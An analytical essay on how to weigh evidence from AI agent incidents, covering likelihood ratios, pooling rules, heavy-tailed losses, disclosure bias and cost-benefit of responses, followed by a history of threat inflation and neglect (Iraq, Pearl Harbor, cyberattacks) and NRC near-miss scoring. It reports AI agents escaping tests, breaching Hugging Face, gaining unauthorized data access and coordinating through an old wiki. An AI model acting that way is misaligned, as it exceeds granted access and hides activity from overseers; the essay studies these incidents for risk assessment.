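Alexander had argued years earlier that dramatic events should usually change opinions very little. In Astral Codex Ten's *Against Learning From Dramatic Events*, he imagined someone who considers two theories of laboratory accidents equally likely. The chance of a pandemic from a lab leak is 33% per decade under the first theory and 10% under the second, so the person's overall estimate is about 21%. If COVID-19 turns out to have come from a lab, the probability of the first theory rises from 50% to 76%, but the estimate for the next decade rises only to 27.5%. If it didn't, the estimate falls to about 20%. Alexander says anyone who would ban dangerous virus research at 27.5% should probably want to ban it at 20% too.

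The likelihood ratio here is 3.3, slightly higher than in the escape example, but the forecast changes less because the two hypotheses predict fairly similar futures. The same ratio would change the forecast far more if one hypothesis predicted catastrophe and the other predicted only minor inconvenience for system administrators.

Two of the exceptions Alexander lists matter for AI incidents. An event can expose a flaw in the model someone was using, or it can be so improbable on their existing view that a single case should change that view a great deal. An analyst who had given an escape a probability of 0.01 under "ordinary fault" would have a likelihood ratio of 90 and should go from 10% to 91%. Two sensible people can therefore react very differently to the same news. It also means that someone who was shocked in July but did not change their view of AI risk should explain why.

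### When comparison classes disagree

Likelihoods determine how an incident should change an estimate, but an analyst may start with two estimates. Suppose one comparison class, software faults, implies a one-in-a-million chance that this kind of failure eventually leads to catastrophe, and another, self-spreading hazards, implies a one-in-100 chance. The analyst gives the first class a weight of 0.9 and the second a weight of 0.1. There are two common ways to combine the estimates.

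The *arithmetic average* multiplies each probability by its weight and adds the results:

0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001, or about 1 in 1,000.

The *weighted geometric mean* raises each probability to the power of its weight and multiplies the results, which amounts to averaging the exponents:

10^(−6 × 0.9) × 10^(−2 × 0.1) = 10^(−5.6), or about 1 in 400,000.

Strictly, the result needs rescaling so that the chances of catastrophe and no catastrophe add up to one, but at probabilities this small the adjustment makes almost no difference. The same two opinions with the same weights give answers that differ by a factor of 400.

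Which rule is right depends on why there are two numbers. In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) work out when each rule gives the exact probability. Averaging is exact when only one of several cases applies and nobody knows which. Their example is a question about "Cambridge" that has a 30% chance of a yes if it means the English city and 80% if it means the one in Massachusetts. If both readings are equally likely, the chance of a yes is 55%.

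An argument about trusting one's own calculations leads to the same rule. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that when an expert calculates a tiny risk, the figure assumes the calculation is sound. If the chance of an error in the argument is much larger than the calculated risk, the estimate is suspect. Their test case is the safety argument for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. The analyst with two classes can read the 0.1 as the chance that "it's only a software fault" is the wrong way to look at the incident. The one-in-a-million figure then hardly affects the average. If it were one in a trillion, the average would still be 1 in 1,000, but the geometric mean would fall to 1 in 100 billion. Under the geometric rule, an overconfident calculation can therefore hide a warning, which is the error Ord and colleagues want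 to prevent.

The geometric mean has a good defense in a different situation, where several people judge the same question and each has taken everything into account. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that the geometric mean gives weight to experts' low probabilities and has typically done better than averaging on real forecasts. Someone who says one in a million when others say one in 100 may know something. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, illustrate its strength and its limit with a coin. One person sees 70 heads in 100 tosses and another sees 30 in a different 100. Averaging their beliefs about the coin's bias gives a curve with two humps, as if the coin leaned strongly one way or the other. Geometric pooling gives the belief that 50 heads in 100 tosses would justify. That belief has the right center but reflects only half the evidence, because the two people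 saw 200 tosses between them.

Multiplying the odds from separate estimates gives a combined estimate of the right strength when the evidence is independent. Tammet and colleagues simulate a case in which two models start from even odds, examine independent evidence, and each report 80%. The correct combined probability is 94%. Using this method on commentators' estimates about an AI incident would greatly overstate the evidence, because most of them have read the same company statement. Five people who each say 80% after reading the same blog post have about as much evidence between them as one person who read it.

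Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, argue that averaging probabilities can be justified as a fair procedure but not as a way of getting at the truth, and that the choice between geometric pooling and multiplication depends on whether people share their information. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends averaging for cases such as two experts who say 1% and 10% when the listener has no idea whom to trust. The average is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives about 3.2%. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) explains that no formula can meet two reasonable demands together: pooling before or after new data arrives should give the same answer, and pooling the chances of two exclusive events separately and adding them should match pooling the chance that either happens.

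The case for averaging seems stronger for comparison classes, because they are rival accounts of what the incident is and the analyst is unsure which one applies. The case is weaker if the incident is partly one thing and partly another. One drawback is that the average is almost exactly the small weight times the large probability, 0.1 × 1 in 100, and nobody can check either number. An alarmist whose class gets a weight of 0.1 can push the average up to almost 10% by choosing a class with a probability near 100%. An analyst should therefore publish the weights and the separate estimates along with the average, so that readers can see which numbers it mostly depends on.

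New evidence should change the weights. If the software-fault class corresponds to "ordinary fault" and the self-spreading class to "growing hazard", the harmless escape raised the weight on "growing hazard" from 0.1 to 0.23. That raises the average chance of catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 435.

### A few mild incidents and a heavy tail

Suppose there have been ten incidents and all were mild. How strongly this suggests that future incidents will be mild depends on how losses are distributed. If the distribution has a heavy tail, ten mild incidents are very weak evidence.

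A *Pareto law* with exponent 1 is a simple example. The chance that a loss exceeds some multiple of the minimum is one divided by that multiple. If the smallest loss anyone counts is $1,000, one incident in ten costs more than $10,000 and one in 1,000 costs more than $1 million. The chance that ten incidents include none above $1 million is 0.999¹⁰, or about 99%.

A more reassuring hypothesis is that losses follow the same pattern but can never exceed $1 million. Under this hypothesis, the probability that ten incidents would all be mild is 100%. The likelihood ratio of the heavy tail to the capped hypothesis is therefore 0.99, so an analyst who began evenly divided between the two would still assign the heavy tail a probability of 49.7%. Halving the odds of the heavy tail would take about 700 incidents without a large one. But if the heavy tail continues up to $1 billion, the one incident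 in 1,000 that costs more than $1 million accounts for half of the expected loss.

The estimate also depends on the exponent, which a few cases don't determine precisely. With an exponent of 0.5 and the same $1 billion ceiling, ten incidents have a 73% chance of including none above $1 million, even though the expected loss per incident is about 70 times as large. Using the exact size of each loss helps somewhat, but an exponent estimated from ten cases still has a standard error of roughly a third of its value.

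Alexander applied similar reasoning to terrorism in his essay on dramatic events. Before September 2001, he argued, analysts could have fitted a curve to the smaller attacks, concluded that an enormous one would come every 50 years or so, and prepared for it. They would then have had little reason to change course when it happened. "It's always a power law," he wrote. That is too strong, and nobody has enough data on AI losses to know whether they follow one. Still, an analyst who relies on a short run of mild incidents should state that doing so assumes a thin tail.

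### Which incidents become public

In practice, the analyst observes a report of an escape, so the likelihood ratio should use the probability of hearing about such an incident. That probability depends on how many tests companies run and what they tell people. The likelihoods so far were based on the assumption that the analyst observes the escape directly.

The more tests are run, the less a report of at least one incident helps to distinguish between hypotheses. Suppose an agent escapes in 1 test run out of 10,000 under "ordinary fault" and in 3 out of 10,000 under "growing hazard". For a single run, the likelihood ratio is 3. Over 10,000 runs, the chance of at least one escape is 63% under the first hypothesis and 95% under the second, so the ratio is only 1.5. Over 50,000 runs, an escape is nearly certain under both, so a report that one occurred is almost no evidence either way. The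 useful figure is then the number of escapes, which should be about 5 under the first hypothesis and about 15 under the second, but few outsiders know how many runs there were.

The number of known incidents also depends on how much people search. Fowler (2026) reports in *Fragments* that publicity in July prompted Anthropic to check its own models, and that it found three incidents in which they had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' data. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe more cases at OpenAI that surfaced around the start of September, including agents that used an old wiki to communicate with one another. The count rose because people had started looking, as it did when companies reviewed logs in September. The findings still matter because Anthropic might have found nothing, which would have favored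 "ordinary fault".

Companies also choose what to publish. *AI 185* reports that OpenAI had decided not to disclose the wiki incident, which took place before the intrusion and changes the interpretation of the timeline. Platformer points out that OpenAI did not have to release as much detail about July as it did. When disclosure is voluntary, a lack of reports is weak evidence of safety. Suppose an analyst expects two incidents a year if the faults are ordinary and six if the hazard is growing. If companies report every incident, a year without reports is about 55 times as likely with ordinary faults as with a growing hazard. If they report one incident in ten, it is only about 1.5 times as likely.

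Severity probably affects disclosure too, though it is hard to be sure in which direction. A company has more to lose by admitting a serious incident, but a serious incident is also harder to hide, especially if the victim speaks first. Hugging Face announced the July intrusion before it knew whose model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). If the incidents that reach the public are mostly harmless ones, an analyst should expect to read "no one was hurt" under either hypothesis, and even lowering the estimate from 25% to 23% is too much.

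Some people suspected the opposite bias, that OpenAI was advertising the power of its models. Astral Codex Ten answers this with another likelihood argument. Altman said the company paused training after the incident, which costs money, and a company that wanted publicity would be unlikely to invent an incident that made it stop work. Alexander admits the argument fails if OpenAI had needed to stop for other reasons.

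### When a response is worth its cost

An analyst doesn't have to settle on one probability before recommending anything. A response is worth making when

chance of disaster × size of the loss × share of that loss the response prevents > cost of the response.

The cost of a response includes the work people didn't do because of it. If a $2 million response would halve the probability of a $10 billion disaster, it breaks even when that probability is 1 in 2,500. This threshold lies between the arithmetic average of 1 in 1,000 and the geometric mean of 1 in 400,000, so the response is worth its cost under the first pooling rule but not the second. Tammet and colleagues prove that averaging, geometric pooling and multiplying the odds of two equally weighted reports always give the same answer about whether an event is more likely than not. With catastrophic risks, the threshold for action is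 usually far below one half, where the rules can disagree.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that probabilities this rough can still justify spending money, because doing nothing is also a choice and people who manage risk have always worked with imprecise and contested estimates. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger*, for example, had no large statistical trials to draw on. The "low bar" of the title means that a large enough possible disaster justifies action even at a low probability.

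Acting on small chances of enormous disasters invites the objection known as Pascal's mugging, that anyone can then demand anything by describing a large enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that the probabilities people give for AI disasters are far from tiny. That reply is fair for AI as a whole but less convincing for a single incident, where the chance of disaster may well be one in many thousands and may come from a comparison class that somebody picked. A better protection is to begin with responses small enough that a moderate probability justifies them, and to use them to find out whether larger ones make sense.

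Such steps can be worth much more than they cost. In another illustrative case, the analyst puts the probability of a growing hazard at 23%. If the hazard is growing, there is a 1 in 100 chance of losing $10 billion, so the expected loss is $100 million, compared with only $10,000 if the fault is ordinary. Withdrawing the model would remove the risk but cost $30 million. Without further information, the company should leave the model running, since the overall expected loss is only $23 million. But suppose that for $200,000 investigators can repair the fault, rerun the task and see whether the agent finds another way out. If this test reliably distinguishes the two hypotheses, the company withdraws the model only if the hazard is growing, and its expected cost falls from $23 million to about $7 million. Even if the test misses a growing hazard one time in five and raises a false alarm one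 time in ten, the expected cost is about $12.6 million.

If a reversible step turns out to be a mistake, all that is lost is the time until someone undoes it. After the July intrusion, OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the research prototype involved and restricted researchers' access to it. The company can restore the model if the worry proves excessive, and investigators can still study it if the worry proves justified, whereas deleting it would have destroyed evidence. Anthropic's check of its own models was also worthwhile, because it widened the inquiry from one company's incident to how the industry runs its tests.

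Gathering more information can become a way of putting off a decision. A test is worth running only if some result would change what the company does. In the example, the company should write down before the rerun that it will withdraw the model if the agent finds a second way out.

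## How security analysts have exaggerated and underrated threats

Analysts usually get their probabilities from other people, some of whom have a reason to want a high number or a low one. Security scholars have studied this problem mainly through wars and surprise attacks. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons that turned out not to exist. In 1941 Japan crippled the American battle fleet at Pearl Harbor, although US officials had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages for more than a year.

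Thrall and Cramer (2009), in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, define *threat inflation* as an effort by elites to create concern about a threat "beyond the scope and urgency that disinterested analysis would justify". In a chapter for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the defense analyst Benjamin Friedman uses the term more loosely, for any speech that gives an exaggerated sense of danger. Even true statements can fit this definition. For example, someone might warn a beginner on a gentle New Hampshire ski slope about avalanches by citing deaths in the Canadian Rockies, but leave out how unlikely an avalanche is in New Hampshire.

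*Threat deflation* is the opposite error, presenting or treating a threat as smaller than the available evidence warrants.

### Four explanations of inflation

Thrall and Cramer's book sets four explanations of threat inflation against one another: realism, domestic politics, psychology and constructivism.

Realists hold that states compete for security with no higher authority to protect them. A government can count a neighbor's tanks but can't know what the neighbor intends, and it may not survive a wrong guess, so it assumes the worst. On this view, some exaggeration of threats is ordinary caution. That doesn't explain much about the exaggerated threat from Iraq, whose army the United States had routed in 1991. Friedman offers a different realist explanation, that the United States exaggerates threats because it has too much power. Strong rivals force a state to be careful about its commitments.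 The United States is safe enough to pursue distant goals with little burden on most voters, and its leaders present those goals as matters of safety because danger wins support for foreign policy better than anything else.

Domestic politics encourages people to exaggerate threats. Power in Washington is spread among committees, agencies and interest groups, and any of them can block a new policy. Friedman says that people who want change therefore warn of danger to bring the public into the fight. The warnings rarely work, so advocates make them more alarming.

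His theory also predicts when governments will do too little. They may hardly react when a response would benefit everyone but its costs would fall on a few. They will probably overreact when the benefits would go to a few organizations and the costs would be spread thinly, because those organizations will campaign for the response and nobody else will bother to object. New threats get slow responses because no organization depends on them yet, while organizations that depend on old threats keep emphasizing them after the danger has gone. Colin Powell, the top US military officer when the Cold War ended, later recalled that "we lost our best enemy" (quoted in another Cato Institute essay). Strict limits on AI agents would cost a few developers a lot and benefit everyone else a little, so Friedman's reasoning suggests that governments will underreact to AI incidents.

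Kahneman and Renshon (2009) argue in *Hawkish Biases* that nearly all the biases psychologists have recently discovered, which are errors people make sincerely, make a hawk's advice more persuasive than it deserves to be. One is the *fundamental attribution error*, which means explaining other people's behavior by their character and neglecting their situation. In one experiment, participants read essays for or against Fidel Castro and took them as evidence of the writers' opinions, even when they knew the writers had not chosen which side to argue. A government that thinks this way treats a rival's hostile acts as proof of its nature and its concessions as forced by circumstances, so nothing the rival does can reassure it.

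Another bias, *pseudo-certainty*, bears directly on worst cases. Suppose a game has a 75% chance of ending immediately with no prize. Before it starts, the player must choose whether, if it continues, to take $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $45. In one study, 74% of people chose the $30. But because the game may end first, the choice is between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. When the researchers presented those overall odds, 58% preferred the $45.

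Kahneman and Renshon see the same mistake in the Israeli debate of the 1970s about returning the Sinai peninsula to Egypt. Hawks argued that Israel would need the territory if war came, but gave too little weight to the chance that returning it would prevent war. In an invented example, keeping the Sinai carries a 30% chance of war and a 10% chance of losing if war comes, so the overall chance of defeat is 3%. Returning it doubles the chance of losing a war to 20% but cuts the chance of war to 5%, so the overall chance of defeat falls to 1%. A hawk who compares only the 10% and 20% figures would wrongly conclude that keeping the Sinai is safer.

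Kahneman and Renshon present the biases they describe as hypotheses, because nobody can prove that a bias caused a particular decision. They concede that in the 1930s more politicians should have blamed Hitler's character and fewer should have blamed the Treaty of Versailles. A hawkish bias can also lead people to underrate a threat, as when overconfident leaders go to war because they underestimate the enemy.

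Committees may not reduce hawkish biases. Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues ran three large experiments on how these biases combine in groups, reported in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022). Carly Wayne, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette that groups may be just as likely as individuals to decide in a hawkish direction (*Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call*, 2022).

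Constructivists study the shared ideas and language through which people come to see something as a threat. Once most people accept that the country is in a "war on terror", some objections sound disloyal and politicians stop making them. In the exchange *Selling the Market Short?* (Krebs and Kaufmann, 2005), the political scientist Ronald Krebs argued that opponents of the Iraq war could not have won once the White House had decided to fight. If he is right, better evidence would have made little difference. Duck of Minerva's *Was effective opposition to the Iraq War impossible?* (2005) connects his argument to a broader theory of "rhetorical coercion", in which a speaker leaves opponents with no reply that the audience would accept.

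These explanations can all be partly true, but they imply different remedies. The American Prospect (2012) objects that critics of threat inflation are too quick to assume bad faith when psychology often explains the error. Friedman thinks scholars make the opposite mistake, blaming misperception because their own expertise could correct it and because better analysis doesn't threaten anyone's budget.

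### Iraq, 2002–2003

*Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (Kaufmann 2004) is the most detailed study of a single case. Kaufmann gives four signs of inflation, any of which is enough: claims that disinterested experts would find implausible, worst-case claims on many unrelated questions, double standards in judging evidence, and circular arguments. The second sign is the easiest for an outsider to check. If honest analysis had a one-in-five chance of supporting the worst case on each of four unrelated questions, the chance of it supporting the worst case on all four would be 1 in 625.

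One of the George W. Bush administration's four main claims about Iraq was that its ruler, Saddam Hussein, would attack Americans whatever the consequences. An intelligence estimate of October 2002 judged an unprovoked attack unlikely, and Condoleezza Rice, later Bush's national security adviser, had written in 2000 that any Iraqi weapons of mass destruction would be unusable because using them would bring "national obliteration". The former CIA analyst Kenneth Pollack inferred from seven decisions that Hussein was exceptionally reckless. Kaufmann examines all seven and finds none to be strong evidence of this. For example, Hussein underestimated Iran when he invaded it in 1980, but most of the major powers underestimated it too.

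Officials also claimed that Hussein worked with al-Qaeda and had helped with the attacks of September 2001. The evidence for his role in the attacks came from a single Czech informant, who said that one of the hijackers had met an Iraqi officer in Prague. The FBI and CIA had rejected the story months before Vice President Dick Cheney called it credible in September 2002.

The nuclear claim mattered most. International inspectors had dismantled Iraq's program after the 1991 war, and in late 2002 the CIA thought Iraq would need at least four to eight years to make enough material for a bomb. The administration pointed to aluminum tubes that Iraq was trying to import, supposedly to enrich uranium. But Iraq had ordered 120,000 of them, far too many for that purpose, and their coating suited rockets. Documents about a uranium purchase in Niger were forged, and one was supposedly signed by a minister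 who had left office eleven years earlier.

The fourth claim, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, is harder to judge. Iraq had owned such weapons, had obstructed inspectors until they left in 1998, and could have hidden a small factory. Many experts thought active programs likely. But the certainty was exaggerated. Bush stated as fact that Iraq possessed the weapons, while a Defense Intelligence Agency report in circulation said there was "no reliable information" on whether Iraq was making or storing chemical weapons.

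Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. By early March they had checked 141 sites for nuclear work and found no plausible sign of a revived program. Cheney responded that the head of the nuclear agency was wrong. In *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, Prados uses declassified drafts of government papers to argue that the public campaign for war came before the intelligence findings.

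Kaufmann argues that public debate failed to correct this mainly because the White House changed the question. Most experts agreed that the United States could contain Iraq within its region, so the administration asked instead whether Iraq would attack Americans at home. Suppose 60 of 100 voters prefer containment and 40 prefer war. If the second question frightens 20 of the 60 into supporting war, a majority now favors it, even though no one has changed their mind about whether Iraq could be contained within its region.

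The White House also controlled the evidence, publishing part of the October estimate before Congress voted but withholding forty caveats and dissents until July 2003. More than 130 members of Congress attended hearings in the summer and autumn of 2002, and none of them questioned the claims about Hussein's intentions or the nuclear program. The press relied heavily on officials. In two weeks of network news before the war, only 4% of the 393 people quoted were Americans expressing doubt, and half of those were passers-by or others who didn't represent an expert or advocacy group. Presidents already have more authority on foreign policy than their critics, and the shock of September 2001 made voters less skeptical. Support for an invasion rose from about 50% in August 2002 to 66% in March 2003.

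Kaufmann recommends protecting intelligence agencies from political appointees. That would help with withheld caveats, but probably not with a changed question.

### Other US cases and the "cyber-doom" debate

Cavanaugh (2007), in *From the "Red Juggernaut" to Iraqi WMD*, compares Iraq with early estimates of the Soviet threat and the escalation in Vietnam. He chose cases in which an administration had to persuade Congress and the public, and he calls them manipulation because what officials said differed markedly from what they knew privately. This standard is useful because it can be applied without a neutral expert, but it depends on private records that may take decades to appear. It also misses exaggeration by people who believe what they are saying.

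The early Cold War offers examples of exaggerated threats. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state who oversaw the alarming 1950 policy paper NSC 68, later said that its purpose was to "bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'" into acting. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the claim that the Soviet Union led in missiles, and as president he kept his promise to build more even after he learned from classified briefings that the United States was ahead. *War in Iraq* (Freedman, 2004) describes "a long tradition of overstatement" by leaders preparing the public for sacrifice.

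Computer security analysts also disputed warnings of catastrophe. In *Loving the Cyber Bomb?* (2011), Jerry Brito and Tate Watkins compared warnings of catastrophic cyberattacks with the case for invading Iraq, since officials and contractors were again asking the public to trust evidence it couldn't see. Thomas Rid argued in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012) that an act of war must be violent, serve as a means to an end and have a political purpose. No known cyberattack met all three conditions, and Rid classed such attacks as sabotage, espionage or subversion. In *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (2013), Sean Lawson looked at blackouts, natural disasters and wartime bombing and found that people seldom panic and societies usually recover. Defense Secretary Leon Panetta, by contrast, warned in October 2012 of a "cyber Pearl Harbor".

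Nothing like that has happened, but cyberattacks have done a lot of damage. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers restored it within hours, partly by closing switches by hand at substations, which supports Lawson's argument. In June 2017 the Russian malware NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and cost about $10 billion, by a White House estimate. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its hackers disabled a satellite network on the first day, but missiles did far more harm to the power supply. In 2024 a ransomware attack on a London blood-testing company disrupted several hospitals, and one of them later said that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death.

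The skeptics were therefore right to doubt predictions of catastrophe and to ask for evidence. But anyone who concluded that attacks short of war would cost little would have been badly unprepared for NotPetya. Panetta's defenders can also argue that the worst case remains possible, since US agencies reported in 2024 that Chinese hackers had gained access to American infrastructure in order to disrupt it in a future crisis. Nearly all of this evidence comes from human attackers, so it is a weaker guide to intrusions by AI agents.

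### Warnings that went unheeded

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) is the classic study of a threat that analysts underrated. Wohlstetter distinguished *signals*, pieces of evidence that point to an enemy's real plan, from *noise*, the mass of irrelevant or misleading evidence around them. American officials had plenty of signals. In March 1941 two American officers in Hawaii wrote that the most likely form of attack was an air raid from carriers, perhaps at dawn. In September Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which ships lay in each. US codebreakers read the message in October. On November 27 Washington sent the fleet a "war warning".

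Signs of the coming attack on Pearl Harbor were hard to recognize among so much irrelevant information. Tokyo was asking about ships at Manila, Panama and other ports as well. The war warning named the Philippines, Thailand, the Malay peninsula and Borneo as likely targets, and Japan did invade most of them. Earlier alerts had come to nothing. In early December the fleet's intelligence officer told Admiral Husband Kimmel that he had lost track of Japan's main carriers, and Kimmel asked whether they could be rounding Diamond Head, the headland beside Honolulu. But the carriers had gone silent before, when they were in home waters. About fifty minutes before the bombs fell, two soldiers saw a large formation of aircraft on radar. The lieutenant who took their call was expecting American bombers from California and told them not to worry.

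Wohlstetter argues that analysts had too much evidence before Pearl Harbor and could pick out the right pieces only afterwards. That is a good reply to anyone who calls the commanders fools for ignoring clues. It is a weaker defense of how the Army commander in Hawaii responded to the plain warning of war on November 27. He guarded against sabotage by parking his aircraft close together, which made them an easy target.

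In *Analysis, War, and Decision: Why Intelligence Failures Are Inevitable* (1978), Richard Betts found that the worst mistakes usually come from the leaders who receive intelligence and seldom from the people who collect it. Reacting to weaker warnings can catch more real threats, but it also produces more false alarms. Suppose an agency gets 2,000 reports of possible attacks in a year and four are real. A rule that catches three of the four and wrongly flags 5% of the rest gives about 100 false alarms. A looser rule that catches all four but wrongly flags 20% of the rest gives about 400, so few people will still pay attention to the warnings by the end of the year.

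In the spring of 1973, Israel partly mobilized against an Egyptian attack that never came, although its military intelligence chief insisted that war was unlikely. Being right raised his standing, and in October he again said war was unlikely. Egypt and Syria attacked on October 6, and Israel ordered a general mobilization only that morning.

Some governments see a threat clearly and still do too little. Randall Schweller calls this *underbalancing* in *Unanswered Threats* (2004): a state fails to respond, or responds too weakly, to a dangerous aggressor that it can't appease, even though its effort would make a difference. He blames domestic division. A strong response is likely only if leaders agree that there is a threat and on what to do about it, they and the society are reasonably united, and the government is secure in office. Britain and France knew in the 1930s that Germany was rearming.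 Germany publicly announced an air force and conscription in March 1935 and marched into the Rhineland a year later. But French politicians disagreed about whether Germany or communism was the greater danger.

Britain's response to Hitler was weak partly because it exaggerated the danger of German bombing. A 1937 official estimate held that sixty days of bombing would kill 600,000 people, but bombing killed about 60,000 British civilians in the entire war. Fear of a catastrophe from the air made concessions to Hitler look sensible, and so helped lead Britain to underrate the danger he posed.

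In its 2004 report, the 9/11 Commission described failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. It found more than forty items related to Osama bin Laden in the president's daily intelligence briefings between January 20 and September 10, 2001. One, on August 6, was titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". In July an FBI agent in Phoenix had warned that bin Laden might be sending students to American flying schools. Two of the hijackers were already al-Qaeda suspects in early 2000, when the CIA learned that one had a US visa and the other had flown to Los Angeles, but the agency didn't have them put on a watchlist until late August 2001.

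Most of the specific threats reported in the summer of 2001 pointed to targets abroad, and the 9/11 Commission admitted that it could not know whether any particular step would have stopped the plot. Still, the failure differed from Pearl Harbor because the useful signals were in separate offices and nobody had the job of putting them together.

Each kind of error has helped to cause the other. The Cato Institute essay that quotes Powell says that Hitler's rise taught American officials to confront every potential threat early and relentlessly, which encouraged them to exaggerate the Soviet one. After September 2001 officials gave credence to almost any report of terrorism. The essay cites a calculation by John Mueller and Mark Stewart that the extra $75 billion a year spent on homeland security would have had to prevent 300 attacks like the Boston Marathon bombing annually to be worth the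 money, or one for every $250 million. (That comparison is a little hard on the spending, some of which aimed to prevent a much larger and rarer attack.)

### Testing the two labels

Threat inflation means presenting a threat as greater than a disinterested analysis would, but disinterested analysts are hard to find. Most people with access to classified information work for the government, and many critics have commitments of their own. The Cato Institute, for example, has long wanted a less active foreign policy, which is easier to justify if threats have been exaggerated.

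A 2010 exchange in The New York Review of Books shows how hard it is to judge motives even years later. The political scientist Robert Jervis had expected to blame political pressure for the CIA's mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons. He decided that it was mostly an honest error, because the agency had reached most of its conclusions before the pressure grew and had refused to confirm a link between Hussein and terrorism, though the White House wanted that too. The writer Thomas Powers replied that the estimate was wrong in every detail and in exactly the direction the White House needed, and that German officials had warned the CIA about a key source. I think most readers of the exchange would grant that Jervis has the better argument about the early estimates, but both men agree that top officials' public claims went beyond the intelligence.

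 That gap is enough to call the public claims inflated, whatever the truth about the estimate beneath them.

Hindsight also makes it hard to judge whether someone exaggerated or underrated a threat. Stigler (2016) recalls in *The Danger of False Peril* that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 Kennedy put the chance of war with the Soviet Union "between one in three and even". The absence of war doesn't show that he exaggerated, since an event with a one-in-three chance fails to happen two times out of three. If Japan's carriers had turned back in December 1941, Kimmel's calm would have looked like good judgment. Kahneman and Renshon admit that hindsight may bias their own examples.

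The best reply is to judge a claim only by the evidence that existed when someone made it. Kaufmann mostly does this. If US troops had found a forgotten store of nerve gas in 2003, Bush's claim to know about chemical weapons would still have been inflated, because his own agencies had told him that they didn't know. By the same rule, Kimmel deserves less blame over the carriers than the CIA does over the watchlist, because the CIA already had the facts it needed.

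Famous cases are also a biased sample. Scholars study Iraq because the exaggeration worked and Pearl Harbor because the warning failed. If Friedman is right that alarm rarely works, there must be many inflated threats that nobody remembers. Successful warnings are also easy to miss because, as Betts pointed out, a government that heeds a warning may deter the attack, making the warning look like a false alarm. Kaufmann accepts that a single case can't show how common such failures are, and asks for comparisons with failed attempts to inflate threats, other democracies and dictatorships. Until someone makes those comparisons, we can learn a lot from the famous cases about how these errors happen but almost nothing about how often they do.

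### Signs to check before the outcome is known

An analyst can ask who gains if people believe a claim. In 2002 the officials who described the Iraqi threat already wanted the war, while in 1941 nobody in Hawaii stood to gain from underrating Japan. The question separates these two cases fairly well, but it would also have cast doubt on the best forecast of 1941. That August, an Army air study predicted a dawn attack by as many as six carriers, the number Japan used, and the study also included a request for 180 heavy bombers. A motive is a reason to look for independent evidence, but it never refutes a claim. The same applies to the suspicion that AI companies play up incidents as marketing.

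Checking whether *worst cases come with probabilities* hardly helps to separate exaggerated threats from underrated ones. Bush warned that the first certain proof of an Iraqi nuclear weapon might be its use, but gave no odds. The officers who predicted a carrier raid on Hawaii didn't give any either. In both cases, without odds, nobody could compare the danger with the drawbacks of a response, such as wearing out crews and engines by flying patrols every day.

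*Recorded dissent* is a useful indicator mainly for insiders, because published assessments may leave it out. The full October 2002 estimate on Iraq showed that State Department analysts rejected the claim that Iraq wanted aluminum tubes for its nuclear program. The public version omitted the dissents, so the analysts appeared to agree. Before Pearl Harbor in 1941, few people saw enough of the evidence to disagree about it. An outsider should ask whether caveats were removed from a published assessment, and treat a refusal to answer as a mild warning.

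Both cases included a *falsifiable prediction*. The White House said that Iraq had weapons and an active nuclear program, and Washington told the fleet to expect a Japanese attack within days. The cases differ most in what happened when evidence arrived. In Iraq, inspectors searched for almost four months without finding what the White House had described, yet officials became no less certain. Staying certain despite such evidence is the strongest of the four signs of inflation, but it takes time to observe, and in Hawaii only ten days passed between the warning and the attack.

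All four signs are more useful for detecting exaggeration than neglect. To detect neglect, it helps to compare a warning with what its recipients did. On November 27, Washington warned the Army commander in Hawaii of war with Japan. He reported back that he had taken precautions against sabotage, and nobody in Washington wrote back to ask about the difference.

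## What near misses reveal and how people read them

Historians judge a warning after they know what followed it, but nuclear regulators try to estimate numerically how serious it is without waiting to see whether a disaster follows. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a program that does this for failures at American reactors going back to 1969, almost none of which hurt anyone.

### Scoring an event that hurt nobody

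The program deals with *core damage*, an accident in which the reactor's fuel overheats because water no longer cools it. The NRC has a computer model of each plant that lists the ways this could happen. One branch might start with a broken pipe and continue through the safeguards, such as whether the reactor shuts down and whether the pumps inject water. Each step has a probability of failure.

To score a real event, an analyst edits the model to match what happened. If a pump failed, the analyst sets its probability of failure to 1, but leaves equipment that worked or wasn't needed with roughly its usual chance of failing. The model then gives the probability that the event would have ended in core damage. If the plant kept running with something broken, the analyst also subtracts the risk the plant would have had anyway over the same period.

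The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) generally classifies an event as a precursor if its score is at least 1 in a million. A precursor is "important" at 1 in 10,000 and "significant" at 1 in 1,000, and the NRC reports significant precursors to Congress. A contractor fully reviews 100 to 200 plant reports a year and discards about 85% of them. A second analyst checks every remaining case, and the plant's owner gets 30 days to comment on any that qualify as precursors. One NRC summary reports 138 precursors in a decade.

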